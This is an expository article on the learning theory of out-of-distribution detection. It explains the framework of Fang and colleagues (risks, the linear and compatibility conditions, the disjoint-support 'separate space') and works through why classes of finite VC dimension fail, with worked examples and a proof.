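# Disjoint supports and the learnability of out-of-distribution detection

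## Out-of-distribution detection as a learning problem

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the source of a machine-learning system's training data. Inputs that do come from that source are called in-distribution (ID). OOD detection is needed because ordinary classifiers return an answer for any input. For example, a self-driving car's vision system trained on footage of dry roads in daylight will still label every frame on its first night in a snowstorm, and the labels alone will not show that conditions have changed. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, mention novel driving conditions as a typical case and describe the simplest remedy, which is to detect such inputs and decline to classify them.

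The engineers have examples of only one class. They can film dry roads in daylight, but they cannot film "everything that is not a dry road in daylight", and it is not clear what a fair sample of that would be. Leslie Valiant, who founded the mathematical theory of learnability, made the same point in 1984 when he wrote that one can reasonably discuss the distribution of elephants' attributes, but perhaps not the distribution of the attributes of non-elephants. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) quote this remark in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* and study the general problem, positive-only learning, in which a learner receives examples of one class and is then tested on both. OOD detection with two labels is a case of this, with ID as the positive class.

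### Domains and risks

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of possible inputs, and take two probability distributions over it, $D_{in}$ for the familiar data and $D_{out}$ for the unfamiliar. The learner, which is an algorithm, receives a sample $S$ of $n$ independent draws from $D_{in}$ and nothing from $D_{out}$. It returns a detector $h$, with $h(x)=1$ if the detector accepts $x$ as ID and $h(x)=0$ if it rejects $x$ as OOD. The inputs that $h$ accepts form its acceptance region, and to choose a detector is simply to choose such a region. At test time the inputs come from a mixture,

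$$D_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,D_{in} + \alpha\,D_{out},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of OOD inputs, which the learner does not know. (In the multi-class version the detector must also sort the inputs it accepts into the right ID classes; the difficulties discussed here arise without that.)

A detector can go wrong in two ways. Its ID risk is the share of ID inputs that it wrongly rejects, and its OOD risk is the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts:

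$$R_{in}(h) = \Pr_{x\sim D_{in}}[h(x)=0], \qquad R_{out}(h) = \Pr_{x\sim D_{out}}[h(x)=1].$$

The alpha-risk weighs the two by how often each kind of input turns up:

$$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{in}(h) + \alpha\,R_{out}(h).$$

Suppose a detector rejects 5% of ID inputs and accepts 20% of OOD inputs. With $\alpha = 0.1$ its alpha-risk is $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.065$; with $\alpha = 0.5$ it is 0.125. A low alpha-risk can be misleading when $\alpha$ is small, since a detector that accepts everything, and so detects nothing, scores only 0.1 at $\alpha = 0.1$. Partly for this reason, practitioners tend to report measures that do not depend on $\alpha$, such as the share of OOD inputs a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs.

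A pair $(D_{in}, D_{out})$ is a domain, and a domain space is the set of domains the learner must handle. The learner's designer may know the domain space, but not which domain the sample came from. The choice of domain space therefore encodes any assumption about how in-distribution and out-of-distribution data relate.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) set up the problem slightly differently in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, whose framework most later theory builds on. They count $\alpha$ as part of the domain, so their basic object is the mixture rather than the pair. They work mainly with domain spaces that, if they contain one mixture of two distributions, contain every other mixture of the same two. A single detector must therefore do well at every $\alpha$. The sample comes only from $D_{in}$ and contains no information about $\alpha$, so the learner cannot use it to adjust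 the detector to $\alpha$.

Two domain spaces matter most here. The total space contains every domain, including those in which unfamiliar inputs look exactly like familiar ones. The separate space contains only the domains whose ID and OOD supports are disjoint. The support of a distribution is the set of points whose every neighbourhood, however small, has positive probability, and the condition is

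$$\mathrm{supp}\,D_{in} \cap \mathrm{supp}\,D_{out} = \emptyset.$$

Supports are always closed sets, meaning that they include their own boundaries, so two supports can overlap even when the distributions almost never produce the same number. For example, the uniform distributions on $[0,1]$ and $[1,2]$ both have the point 1 in their supports, so this domain is not in the separate space. It would be if the second interval were $[1.001, 2]$. The definition requires no minimum gap, so the separate space contains domains whose supports are separated by arbitrarily small distances.

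### What it means to learn

The learner picks its detector from a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$, which in practice might be the set of all detectors obtained by varying the weights of a particular neural network. The excess risk is the difference between the chosen detector's risk on a domain and the lowest risk achievable within $\mathcal{H}$ on that domain.

Fang and colleagues' definition of learnability, written here with $\alpha$ separate from the domain, runs as follows. Detection is uniformly learnable for a domain space and a class $\mathcal{H}$ if there is a learner $A$ and a decreasing sequence $r_1, r_2, \dots$ that tends to zero, such that

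$$\mathbb{E}_{S\sim D_{in}^n}\Big[R_\alpha(A(S)) - \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} R_\alpha(h)\Big] \le r_n$$

for every sample size $n$, every domain in the space and every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The expectation averages over the luck of the sample, and "inf" stands for the lowest risk that the class reaches or approaches.

The sequence $r_n$ is chosen before the domain, so a single sequence has to cover every domain. A learner might need a thousand samples on one domain, a million on the next, and so on without limit. Its excess risk may fall to zero on each domain, but no single $r_n$ bounds it on all of them, so the learner does not meet the definition. With uniform learnability, an engineer can choose a sample size before she knows which domain she is in.

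An equivalent form of this requirement gives "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning its name. For every accuracy $\varepsilon$ and every failure probability $\delta$, there must be a sample size beyond which the excess risk is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, on every domain. If the expected excess is at most $r_n$, then by Markov's inequality the probability that the excess exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most $r_n/\varepsilon$, so any $n$ with $r_n \le \varepsilon\delta$ is large enough. Conversely, the excess never exceeds 1, so the PAC condition keeps its expectation below $\varepsilon + \delta$, and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ can shrink to 0 as $n$ grows.

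### The ordinary case, and VC dimension

In ordinary PAC learning the learner gets labelled examples of both classes, from the same distribution on which it will later face its test. Intervals on a line show how this works. Suppose that some unknown interval fixes the labels: points inside it are positive, points outside negative. Let the learner return the smallest interval that contains all the positive examples. This interval lies inside the true one, so its only errors are the strips it misses at the two ends. Mark off, at each end of the true interval, a strip with probability $\varepsilon/2$. (If the whole interval has probability below $\varepsilon$, there is nothing to prove.) Once the sample has a point in each strip, the error is at most $\varepsilon$. The chance that $n$ draws all miss a given strip is $(1-\varepsilon/2)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n/2}$, so the learner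 fails with probability at most $2e^{-\varepsilon n/2}$. That is below $\delta$ as soon as

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Seventy-four examples are enough to keep the error to at most 10% with a probability of at least 95%. This bound is the same for every distribution over the line, so theorists call it distribution-free.

Intervals are easy to learn because they can label a set of points in relatively few ways. VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) makes this precise. A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Intervals shatter any two points on the line, because some interval contains both, some only the left one, some only the right one, and some neither. They cannot shatter three points, because no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one,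 so their VC dimension is 2. Unions of two intervals have VC dimension 4, and the class of all finite unions of intervals has infinite VC dimension.

The classical theorem, often called the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, is that a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. If the VC dimension is finite, a large enough sample gives a good estimate of every member's error rate at once, so the learner can return whichever member makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. If it is infinite, the class shatters sets of every size, so for any $n$ there are $2n$ points that it can label in every way. A sample of $n$ leaves at least half of these points unseen, and the learner can only guess their labels because the labels it has seen don't constrain them. Since this is true for every $n$, no sample size is enough.

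Both arguments rely on labelled examples from both classes. The interval learner above can ignore its negative examples, but intervals are a special case, and even they allow this only when an interval determines the labels. Ben-David and colleagues prove that, with positive examples alone, finite VC dimension no longer guarantees learnability.

The proviso about the labels raises the distinction between realizable and agnostic learning. A domain space is realizable for a class if the class can reach zero risk, exactly or in the limit, on each of its domains. Agnostic learning drops that condition and requires only a risk close to the best in the class. For example, let $D_{in}$ be uniform over $[0,1] \cup [2,3]$, let $D_{out}$ be uniform over $[1.3, 1.7]$, and let $\alpha = 0.5$. The supports are disjoint, and a detector that accepts exactly the two ID pieces makes no mistakes. If the class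 contains only intervals, however, no detector in it can do this. An interval that covers one piece rejects half of the ID inputs, for an alpha-risk of 0.25, while an interval that covers both also accepts all the OOD inputs, for an alpha-risk of 0.5. The best an interval can achieve is 0.25, so an agnostic learner must get close to that.

With labelled examples of both classes, agnostic learning needs more samples but still requires only finite VC dimension. The learner counts each interval's mistakes and picks the interval with the fewest. A learner that sees only ID data can count wrong rejections but not wrong acceptances, so a detector that accepts everything never makes a mistake the learner can count.

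Garov and Chaudhuri let the learner know $\alpha$ in advance. They show that this does not affect learnability in the realizable case, but makes their requirement weaker than Fang and colleagues' in the agnostic case, so results under the two definitions are not always comparable.

### Where the question came from

The question of whether OOD detection is learnable in this sense grew out of open-set learning, where a classifier must recognise inputs from classes that were absent from its training data. Si Liu and colleagues gave PAC guarantees for this problem in 2018, but their method needs test data during training. In *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021) presented an algorithm that does not. It generates artificial points across the input space, estimates where data from the known classes are sparse, and trains the classifier to assign the artificial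 points in those regions to an extra "unknown" class. Under their assumptions, the excess risk shrinks at a rate close to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

This guarantee, called "almost agnostic" PAC learnability, is weaker than uniform learnability. The learner gets within $\varepsilon + \varepsilon_0$ of the best hypothesis in the class, where the extra tolerance $\varepsilon_0$ can be arbitrarily small but must be fixed beforehand, and the necessary sample size may depend on the domain. The guarantee also requires a strong assumption about the class. Roughly, the class must contain a hypothesis that separates known from unknown without error over the whole input space, and it must also contain the combination of that hypothesis with every other one in the class. The open problems listed in the paper include what happens without this assumption and whether full agnostic PAC learnability is possible.

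Three of the five authors worked on the second of these problems with new colleagues and produced the 2022 paper whose definitions appear above. It won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards*, Agarwal, Oh and colleagues (2022) praise its three impossibility theorems as easy to apply when judging whether detection is feasible in practice. That seems generous, because the theorems concern the worst case over a whole domain space, and it is seldom obvious which domain space a practical problem belongs to.

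One of the three theorems concerns the separate space, where the supports never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that no learner succeeds there under certain conditions, one of which is that the hypothesis class has finite VC dimension. This is odd because finite VC dimension is sufficient for ordinary learning. Feed-forward neural networks of a fixed size, with the usual activation functions, generally have finite VC dimension. Taken at face value, the theorem suggests that a small class prevents learning and a larger one could allow it, which is the opposite of what one would expect from classical theory.

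## Why overlap defeats detection and what disjoint supports repair

Detection on the total space fails because, when ID and OOD data overlap, the best detector depends on $\alpha$, which the learner cannot infer from its sample. Theorists therefore turned to the separate space.

### Straight lines and bent lines

Fix a detector $h$ and plot its alpha-risk against $\alpha$. The formula $(1-\alpha)R_{in}(h) + \alpha R_{out}(h)$ gives a straight line, which starts at the ID risk when $\alpha = 0$ and ends at the OOD risk when $\alpha = 1$. A learner's average performance is a straight line too. Its sample comes from $D_{in}$ alone, so it returns the same detectors with the same probabilities whatever $\alpha$ is, and

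$$\mathbb{E}_S\,R_\alpha(A(S)) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_S\,R_{in}(A(S)) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_S\,R_{out}(A(S)).$$

The lowest achievable risk behaves differently, because a different detector may be best at each $\alpha$. Its graph is the lower edge of a bundle of straight lines, one for each detector in the class. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) gives the same description of the lowest error rate in ordinary two-class problems. Such an edge may be straight or may bulge upwards, but it never sags below the straight line between its endpoints. Here the endpoints are the lowest ID risk and the lowest OOD risk, so for any class

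$$\inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} R_\alpha(h) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} R_{in}(h) + \alpha\inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} R_{out}(h).$$

The linear condition of Fang and colleagues is that the two sides are equal, for every domain in the space and every $\alpha$.

No learner can succeed without it. Suppose a learner does succeed at every $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ this means that its expected ID risk tends to the lowest ID risk, and at $\alpha = 1$ that its expected OOD risk tends to the lowest OOD risk. Its straight line therefore tends to the right-hand side above. But at each $\alpha$ in between, success means that the line tends to the left-hand side, so the two sides must be equal. (Fang and colleagues' domains stop just short of $\alpha = 1$, a test with no ID inputs at all, and they recover that endpoint by a limit.)

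The linear condition can also be stated without $\alpha$. It holds on a domain exactly when, for every tolerance, the class contains one detector whose ID risk and OOD risk are both within that tolerance of their minimums. If the linear condition holds, a detector whose alpha-risk at $\alpha = 0.5$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest has excess ID and OOD risks that average at most $\varepsilon$. Neither excess can be negative, so neither is above $2\varepsilon$. In the other direction, if a detector's ID and OOD risks are both within $\varepsilon$ of their minimums, its alpha-risk plotted against $\alpha$ is a line at most $\varepsilon$ above the one between the endpoints.

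Theorem 2 of the same paper concerns a domain space consisting of all mixtures of a single pair of distributions. Detection is learnable there if and only if the linear condition holds. The proof of the "if" direction uses a learner that, given a sample of size $n$, returns a detector chosen in advance whose two risks are both within $2/n$ of their minimum. The learner does not use the sample, because there is only one domain and the designer knows which. So when the linear condition fails on a domain, detection is not learnable even for someone who knows both distributions exactly.

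### An example with overlap

Let $D_{in}$ be uniform on $[0, 1]$ and $D_{out}$ uniform on $[0.5, 1.5]$, and let the class contain every detector. Inputs below 0.5 can only be ID and inputs above 1 can only be OOD, so those are easy. The stretch from 0.5 to 1 holds half of each distribution. Accepting it adds $0.5\alpha$ to the risk, and rejecting it adds $0.5(1-\alpha)$. The lowest achievable risk is therefore

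$$\inf_h R_\alpha(h) = 0.5\,\min(\alpha,\,1-\alpha),$$

which climbs from 0 to 0.25 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and then falls back to 0. The linear condition would require it to be 0 throughout, because the class contains a detector with no ID risk and another with no OOD risk.

| $\alpha$ | Lowest possible | Accept $[0, 1]$ | Accept $[0, 0.5]$ | Accept $[0, 0.75]$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
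| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

A detector that accepts exactly $[0, 1]$, where the ID data are, has risk $0.5\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.9$ this is 0.45, when the lowest possible risk is 0.05. Accepting only $[0, 0.5]$ has the same problem at the other end of the graph. No compromise avoids it, because the ID risk and OOD risk of any detector here add up to at least 0.5. At least one of them is therefore 0.25 or more, while the lowest possible risk at the corresponding end of the graph is 0.

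More data would not help. Garov and Chaudhuri remark that whether an input in the overlap counts as ID or OOD is a matter of chance, even to someone who knows the domain.

The calculation works for any pair of distributions with densities $f_{in}$ and $f_{out}$. At each input the best detector compares $(1-\alpha)f_{in}$ with $\alpha f_{out}$ and pays the smaller, so with every detector allowed the lowest risk is

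$$\int \min\{(1-\alpha)f_{in}(x),\ \alpha f_{out}(x)\}\,d\mu(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the measure against which the densities are taken (ordinary length, in the example). *Generalised Pinsker Inequalities* (2009) uses this formula to prove that the curve is concave, since it averages minima of two straight lines. A result of Torgersen's, which the same paper cites, is that every concave curve lying between 0 and $\min(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$ arises from some pair of distributions. The bend can therefore be a sharp corner, as here, or a smooth arc.

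### The theorems about overlap

Theorem 3 of Fang and colleagues generalises the example. It concerns their usual kind of domain space, which contains all mixtures of each pair of distributions in it. The linear condition fails and detection is not learnable if some domain in the space meets two conditions. First, its ID and OOD distributions overlap, meaning that both densities are positive on the same set of positive measure. Second, the class can bring the ID risk and the OOD risk on that domain to zero, though perhaps with different detectors.

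The proof uses an $m$ large enough that both densities exceed $1/m$ on a set of positive measure $s$. On each input in this set, a detector either rejects, which adds at least $(1-\alpha)/m$ per unit of measure to its alpha-risk, or accepts, which adds at least $\alpha/m$. Every detector's alpha-risk is therefore at least $\min(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,s/m$. This bound is positive for every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, but the linear condition would require the lowest risk to be zero.

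The premise about zero risks is easy to meet, because a detector that accepts everything has no ID risk and one that rejects everything has no OOD risk. Fang and colleagues show that when there is one ID class, detectors built from standard neural networks always meet it, so for them any overlap rules out learning. But the theorem does need the premise. If the class of detectors in the example contained only the one that accepts $[0, 1]$, the lowest risk would be $0.5\alpha$, which is linear in $\alpha$. Detection would then count as learnable even though the detector accepts half of all OOD inputs, because learnability is judged against the best detector in the class. When several ID classes overlap one another, no detector can classify the ID inputs perfectly, so the ID risk may stay above zero. Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection is learnable in some such cases despite an overlap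 with OOD data.

Theorem 4 covers the total space and assumes only that the class contains two detectors that disagree about some input $x$. Let both $D_{in}$ and $D_{out}$ put all their probability on $x$. The detector that accepts $x$ has no ID risk and the detector that rejects it has no OOD risk, so Theorem 3 applies. The learner's sample is $n$ copies of $x$, which fully describe $D_{in}$ but give no basis for deciding whether to accept $x$.

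### An experiment, and what it can show

Fang and colleagues arrived at the linear condition through an experiment with artificial data. They placed ten ID classes in a row in the plane, each uniform over a square of side 4, with gaps of 20 between neighbouring squares. The OOD inputs were uniform over a strip measuring 222 units by 5. In one version the strip covered the upper half of every square, and in the other it lay 100 units away.

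They trained a small four-layer network to tell the ten classes apart, using 15,000, 20,000 or 25,000 ID examples. They then turned it into a detector with the free-energy method, which combines the network's ten outputs into one score (essentially the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials) and accepts inputs with high scores. They set the threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs, drew 25,000 OOD inputs, and averaged the alpha-risk over 20 repetitions.

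The detector's risk was linear in $\alpha$ at every sample size, with or without overlap. The lowest achievable risk was also linear when the strip was far from the squares, but it bent when the strip covered part of them, so the detector could not match it at every $\alpha$. In this design, half of the ID data and about 7% of the OOD data fall in the overlap, so the lowest risk is the smaller of $0.5(1-\alpha)$ and $0.072\alpha$, with a corner near $\alpha = 0.87$.

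This illustrates the argument well but does not test it, since the risk of any detector trained without knowing $\alpha$ is linear in $\alpha$ by definition. The version without overlap also cannot show a detector converging to the best risk, because a threshold that always rejects 5% of ID inputs keeps the ID risk near 0.05 however large the sample is, even though a perfect detector exists.

### Does the failure depend on not knowing alpha?

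Knowing $\alpha$ in advance removes much of the difficulty. Garov and Chaudhuri, who assume the learner has this knowledge, point out that it makes detection learnable on some domain spaces with overlap. In the example, a learner who knows that $\alpha = 0.9$ can accept $[0, 0.5]$ and reach the minimum of 0.05.

A learner can meet the definition of learnability without detecting anything. Consider the space of all domains in which $D_{in}$ and $D_{out}$ are the same distribution. The best rule is to accept everything if $\alpha$ is below one half and reject everything if it is above one half. A learner that knows $\alpha$ can follow this rule without any data, and it then meets the definition exactly.

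In the realizable case, knowing $\alpha$ makes no difference. A detector whose alpha-risk is below $\varepsilon\min(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$ at one value of $\alpha$ must have an ID risk and an OOD risk below $\varepsilon$, so its alpha-risk is below $\varepsilon$ at every other value too. But a domain with overlapping densities is never realizable, whatever the hypothesis class. Garov and Chaudhuri also suggest that a learner could estimate $\alpha$ from a batch of unlabelled test inputs. In the example, it could do this by doubling the share of inputs above 1, but only if it knew that half of the OOD distribution lies there.

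Overlap can still prevent learning when the measure of success does not depend on $\alpha$. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the 2022 paper, shows this for a common measure, AUC, which is the probability that a detector's score ranks a random ID input above a random OOD input (with ties counting half). The argument uses the unknown OOD distribution in place of the unknown $\alpha$.

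For example, let $D_{in}$ be uniform on $[0, 1]$, and let the OOD distribution be uniform on either $[0, 0.5]$ or $[0.5, 1]$. A learner that knew which could rank the other half of the interval higher and reach an AUC of 0.75. But for any fixed scoring function, the AUCs in the two cases average 0.5, because an equal mixture of the two OOD distributions is $D_{in}$ itself. The sample has the same distribution in both cases, so in at least one of them the learner's expected AUC is 0.5 or less, no better than random ranking.

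### Overlapping densities and overlapping supports

The obvious remedy is to assume that ID and OOD data do not overlap, either in density or in support. Theorem 3 concerns density overlap, which is absent when some acceptance region contains all the probability of one distribution and none of the other. The separate space requires disjoint supports, which is a stronger condition.

Disjoint supports rule out density overlap. In Euclidean space a distribution's support contains all of its probability, so a detector that accepts exactly the ID support makes no mistakes if the OOD support lies elsewhere. But densities can also avoid overlap when the supports are the same. Let $D_{in}$ be uniform on $[0, 1]$. List the rational numbers in that interval, and let $D_{out}$ give the $k$-th number on the list probability $2^{-k}$. The rationals have total length zero, so the densities do not overlap,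 and a detector that accepts only irrational numbers makes no mistakes. Both distributions have the whole interval as their support, because every interval within it, however short, has positive length and contains rational numbers.

Even simple detectors can nearly separate these distributions, so the example is less exotic than it looks. One such detector accepts the whole interval except for a gap one millionth wide around each of the first ten numbers on the list. This detector is a finite union of intervals, and it rejects about 0.001% of ID inputs and accepts less than 0.1% of OOD inputs.

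Garov and Chaudhuri conflate overlapping supports with overlapping densities when they state that a domain with overlapping supports is not realizable in any class. Their proof uses density overlap, and the statement is false for supports. The earlier uniform distributions on $[0, 1]$ and $[1, 2]$ are a counterexample, because their supports share the point 1 but a detector that accepts $[0, 1]$ has zero risk.

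### One detector for every OOD distribution

If the class contains every detector, having no density overlap is enough to restore the linear condition. Disjoint supports are also assumed because the same ID distribution may occur with many different OOD distributions, and the learner must handle all of them.

Let $D_{in}$ be uniform on $[0, 1]$ again, and let the OOD distribution put all its probability on a single point $x$, which can be anywhere in that interval. For each $x$ there is no density overlap, and a detector that accepts everything in the interval except $x$ has zero risk, so the linear condition holds on each of these domains. But the sample contains no information about $x$, and a detector that was safe for every $x$ would have to reject the whole interval, including all the ID data. Detection is therefore not learnable.

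The linear condition misses this because it looks at one OOD distribution at a time. Fang and colleagues therefore introduce a stronger requirement, the compatibility condition. For each ID distribution in the domain space and every $\varepsilon > 0$, the class must contain a detector $h_\varepsilon$ such that

$$R_{in}(h_\varepsilon) \le \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} R_{in}(h) + \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_{out}(h_\varepsilon) \le \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} R_{out}(h) + \varepsilon$$

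for every OOD distribution that may accompany that ID distribution. The order matters: the detector comes first, and it has to serve all the OOD distributions. With only one possible OOD distribution, the condition reduces to the linear one.

Theorem 8 applies to domain spaces with finitely many ID distributions, any number of OOD distributions, and a bounded input space. As before, the space must contain all mixtures of any pair it contains. According to the theorem, detection is learnable on such a space if and only if the compatibility condition holds, in which case the excess risk can shrink almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

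To prove the "if" half, Fang and colleagues prepare a sequence of ever better detectors for each ID distribution on the list. The learner then needs the sample only to identify the true ID distribution. It compares the sample with a reference sample from each candidate, using a distance between distributions called maximum mean discrepancy, and picks the closest. Because the list is finite, there is a smallest distance between any two candidates, so a large enough sample makes a wrong choice unlikely on every domain at once.

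The "only if" half is not quite right as stated. The published proof finds a sample on which the learner does well against one OOD distribution, then treats the resulting detector as good against all of them. This step fails for some classes. Suppose ID inputs are uniform on $[0, 1]$, the OOD distribution puts all its probability on one of the points $2 + 1/k$ for $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, and each detector in the class accepts $[0, 1]$ and exactly one of those points. Every detector is wrong about some OOD distribution, so compatibility fails. But a learner can use the random digits of its sample to pick one of the first $n$ detectors, so it accepts any given OOD point with probability at most $1/n$. Its excess risk therefore tends to zero uniformly over all domains.

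The gap closes in the case that matters for disjoint supports, where the class contains every detector and zero risk is possible on each domain. We can define a new detector that accepts an input if the learner, given a random sample, accepts it with probability at least one half. If the learner's expected ID risk and OOD risk are at most $\varepsilon$, the new detector's risks are at most $2\varepsilon$, whatever the OOD distribution. Compatibility is therefore necessary in this case.

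Fang and colleagues seem too optimistic in regarding Theorem 8 as the result closest to practice. They reason that developers only ever have finitely many ID datasets, such as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet (two standard collections of labelled images). But the theorem requires finitely many ID distributions, all known to the designer beforehand, and infinitely many distributions could have produced any one dataset. A learner that only has to recognise which of a few known benchmarks its data came from has an unusually easy task.

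Disjoint supports satisfy the compatibility condition as long as the class contains every detector. The detector $h$ that accepts exactly the support of $D_{in}$ rejects ID inputs with probability zero and accepts no inputs from any OOD distribution whose support lies elsewhere, so both risks are zero with no need for $\varepsilon$. If the OOD distribution in the earlier example were uniform on $[1.001, 2.001]$ instead of $[0.5, 1.5]$, accepting $[0, 1]$ would have zero risk at any $\alpha$, and would still have zero risk if the OOD distribution moved anywhere else outside $[0, 1]$. The assumption therefore repairs the problem by ensuring that a perfect detector exists and depends on neither $\alpha$ nor the OOD distribution.

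The learner still has to find that detector. The separate space contains infinitely many ID distributions, so Theorem 8 does not apply to it, and detection can fail there in two ways. First, the class may not be rich enough to contain a good detector. Intervals had this problem in the earlier example with ID data on $[0,1] \cup [2,3]$ and OOD data on $[1.3, 1.7]$. Their lowest alpha-risk there is the smaller of $0.5(1-\alpha)$ and $\alpha$, which is not linear in $\alpha$ even though the ID and OOD data do not overlap. Second, the class may contain a perfect detector for every domain, but the learner may be unable to tell from any finite sample which one to choose.

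## Why a class of finite VC dimension fails even when supports are disjoint

A hypothesis class can be too limited for the separate space. Theorem 5 of Fang and colleagues is that detection is not learnable there if the class has these three properties:

- For every input, the class contains at least one detector that rejects it.
- The VC dimension of the class is finite.
- Acceptance regions can be arbitrarily large, meaning that for every number $m$ some detector in the class accepts more than $m$ inputs.

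(If there are several ID classes, the VC dimension is that of the accept-or-reject decision alone.)

Intervals on a line have all three properties. For any given point, some interval excludes it. The VC dimension is 2, and any interval of positive length contains infinitely many points. Standard neural networks of a fixed size generally have these properties too when the inputs are continuous. Fang and colleagues check that for any given input, some network in the class rejects it. The class also contains networks that accept every input.

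The requirement about rejection excludes some trivial cases, such as a class whose only member accepts everything. This class has VC dimension 0 and an infinite acceptance region, but detection is learnable with it because the learner returns the only detector, which is also the best in the class.

### A gap that no interval can leave out

Suppose the ID distribution puts probability one half on each of 0 and 1, and every OOD input is 0.5. The supports are disjoint, but any interval that contains both 0 and 1 also contains 0.5. As in the earlier example of OOD data between two ID pieces, the lowest alpha-risk is the smaller of $0.5(1-\alpha)$ and $\alpha$, so the linear condition fails and detection is not learnable.

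Suppose the learner returns an interval containing both ID points with probability $p$. Its expected OOD risk is at least $p$ and its expected ID risk is at least $(1-p)/2$, so one of the two is at least 1/3 whatever $p$ is. For each risk, some interval makes it zero, so the learner's excess risk is at least 1/3 at one end of the range of $\alpha$, however many samples it draws.

With labelled examples of both classes, intervals would cause no such trouble, because the labels would show the learner which compromise to make.

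Intervals are not learnable in general even when the learner knows $\alpha$. Let the ID inputs be 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability, let $\alpha = 0.5$, and let the OOD inputs all be 0.5 or all be 1.5. If the OOD inputs are at 0.5, the best interval accepts 1 and 2, for an alpha-risk of 1/6. If they are at 1.5, the best interval accepts 0 and 1, again for 1/6. A learner that knows $\alpha$ and the whole ID distribution, but not which case it faces, can do no better than accept a single ID point, for an alpha-risk of 1/3. Guessing the side gives 1/6 when the guess is right and 2/3 when it is wrong, which averages 5/12. In at least one of the two cases, the learner's excess risk is therefore 1/6 or more.

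### The proof

The general proof finds a gap of this kind in any class of finite VC dimension. It relies on Sauer's lemma, which limits the number of ways in which such a class can label a set of points. If the VC dimension is $v$, the detectors in the class produce at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{v}\binom{m}{i}$$

different patterns of acceptance and rejection on any $m$ points. For fixed $v$ this grows only like $m^v$, while the number of conceivable patterns is $2^m$.

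The following version uses the same construction as Fang and colleagues but reaches the contradiction more directly.

1. Choose $v+2$ inputs that a single detector in the class accepts. Such inputs exist because acceptance regions can be arbitrarily large.

2. Find a pattern that the class lacks. By Sauer's lemma, the class produces at most $2^{v+2} - v - 3$ of the $2^{v+2}$ patterns on these inputs, so at least three are missing. The pattern that accepts all the inputs is not among them, and the one that rejects all the inputs can account for only one. Some missing pattern therefore accepts a non-empty set $A$ of the inputs and rejects a non-empty set $B$, which contains the rest.

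3. Let $D_{in}$ be uniform on $A$, and let $D_{out}$ put all its probability on one point $b$ of $B$. These supports are disjoint, so the domain belongs to the separate space for every choice of $b$.

4. Suppose that a learner succeeds on the separate space with excess risk at most $r_n$. One detector accepts all of $A$, so the lowest ID risk is zero and the learner's expected ID risk is at most $r_n$. Rejecting even one point of $A$ costs an ID risk of at least $1/|A|$, so the learner does this with probability at most $|A|\,r_n$.

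5. For each $b$ in $B$, some detector in the class rejects $b$, so the lowest OOD risk is zero. The learner therefore accepts $b$ with probability at most $r_n$. Its sample comes from $D_{in}$, which is the same for every $b$, so this limit applies to all the points of $B$ at once.

6. Add up the probabilities. The learner makes a mistake somewhere on the $v+2$ inputs with probability at most $(v+2)\,r_n$. If $r_n$ were below $1/(v+2)$, the learner would sometimes return a detector that accepts all of $A$ and rejects all of $B$. The class contains no such detector, so $r_n$ never falls below $1/(v+2)$.

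In the appendix of the 2022 paper, the OOD distribution is uniform on all of $B$. Fang and colleagues use the linear condition to show that if detection were learnable, no detector in the class could reject all of $B$. They then extend the linear condition to mixtures of several OOD distributions, which lets them treat the points of $B$ one at a time and reach a contradiction.

This last step is necessary because the linear condition can hold on the domain with all of $B$. For example, the class of detectors that each reject exactly one point has VC dimension 1. If every ID input is 0 and the OOD inputs are 1 and 2 with equal probability, the best detector rejects one of the two OOD points, so the lowest alpha-risk is $\alpha/2$, which is linear in $\alpha$. If the OOD inputs are instead all 1 or all 2, the class contains a perfect detector for each case, but a sample of zeros is not enough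 to tell the cases apart. The compatibility condition therefore fails, although the linear condition holds on all three domains.

The sample size enters the proof only through $r_n$, and the argument would be unchanged if the learner received a complete description of $D_{in}$ instead of a sample. Learning therefore fails in Theorem 5 because the class lacks a detector that the learner would need, not because the learner has too little data.

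The proof also uses only one acceptance region of $v+2$ points, as Fang and colleagues' own lemma does, although their theorem assumes arbitrarily large ones. The theorem could therefore also cover many finite input spaces. This number can't be lowered in general. Suppose there are only two possible inputs, and the class contains the three detectors that accept at least one of them. Its VC dimension is 1, and its largest acceptance region has two points, which is $v+1$. If the supports are disjoint, all ID inputs are one point and all OOD inputs are the other, so a learner that accepts exactly what it has seen makes no mistakes.

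### How large the failure is

A lower limit of $1/(v+2)$ would matter little for a class whose VC dimension $v$ is very large. If $v$ were a billion, the proof above would rule out only guarantees better than about one in a billion. Counting the different ID sets that the class would have to match shows that large acceptance regions make the failure much worse.

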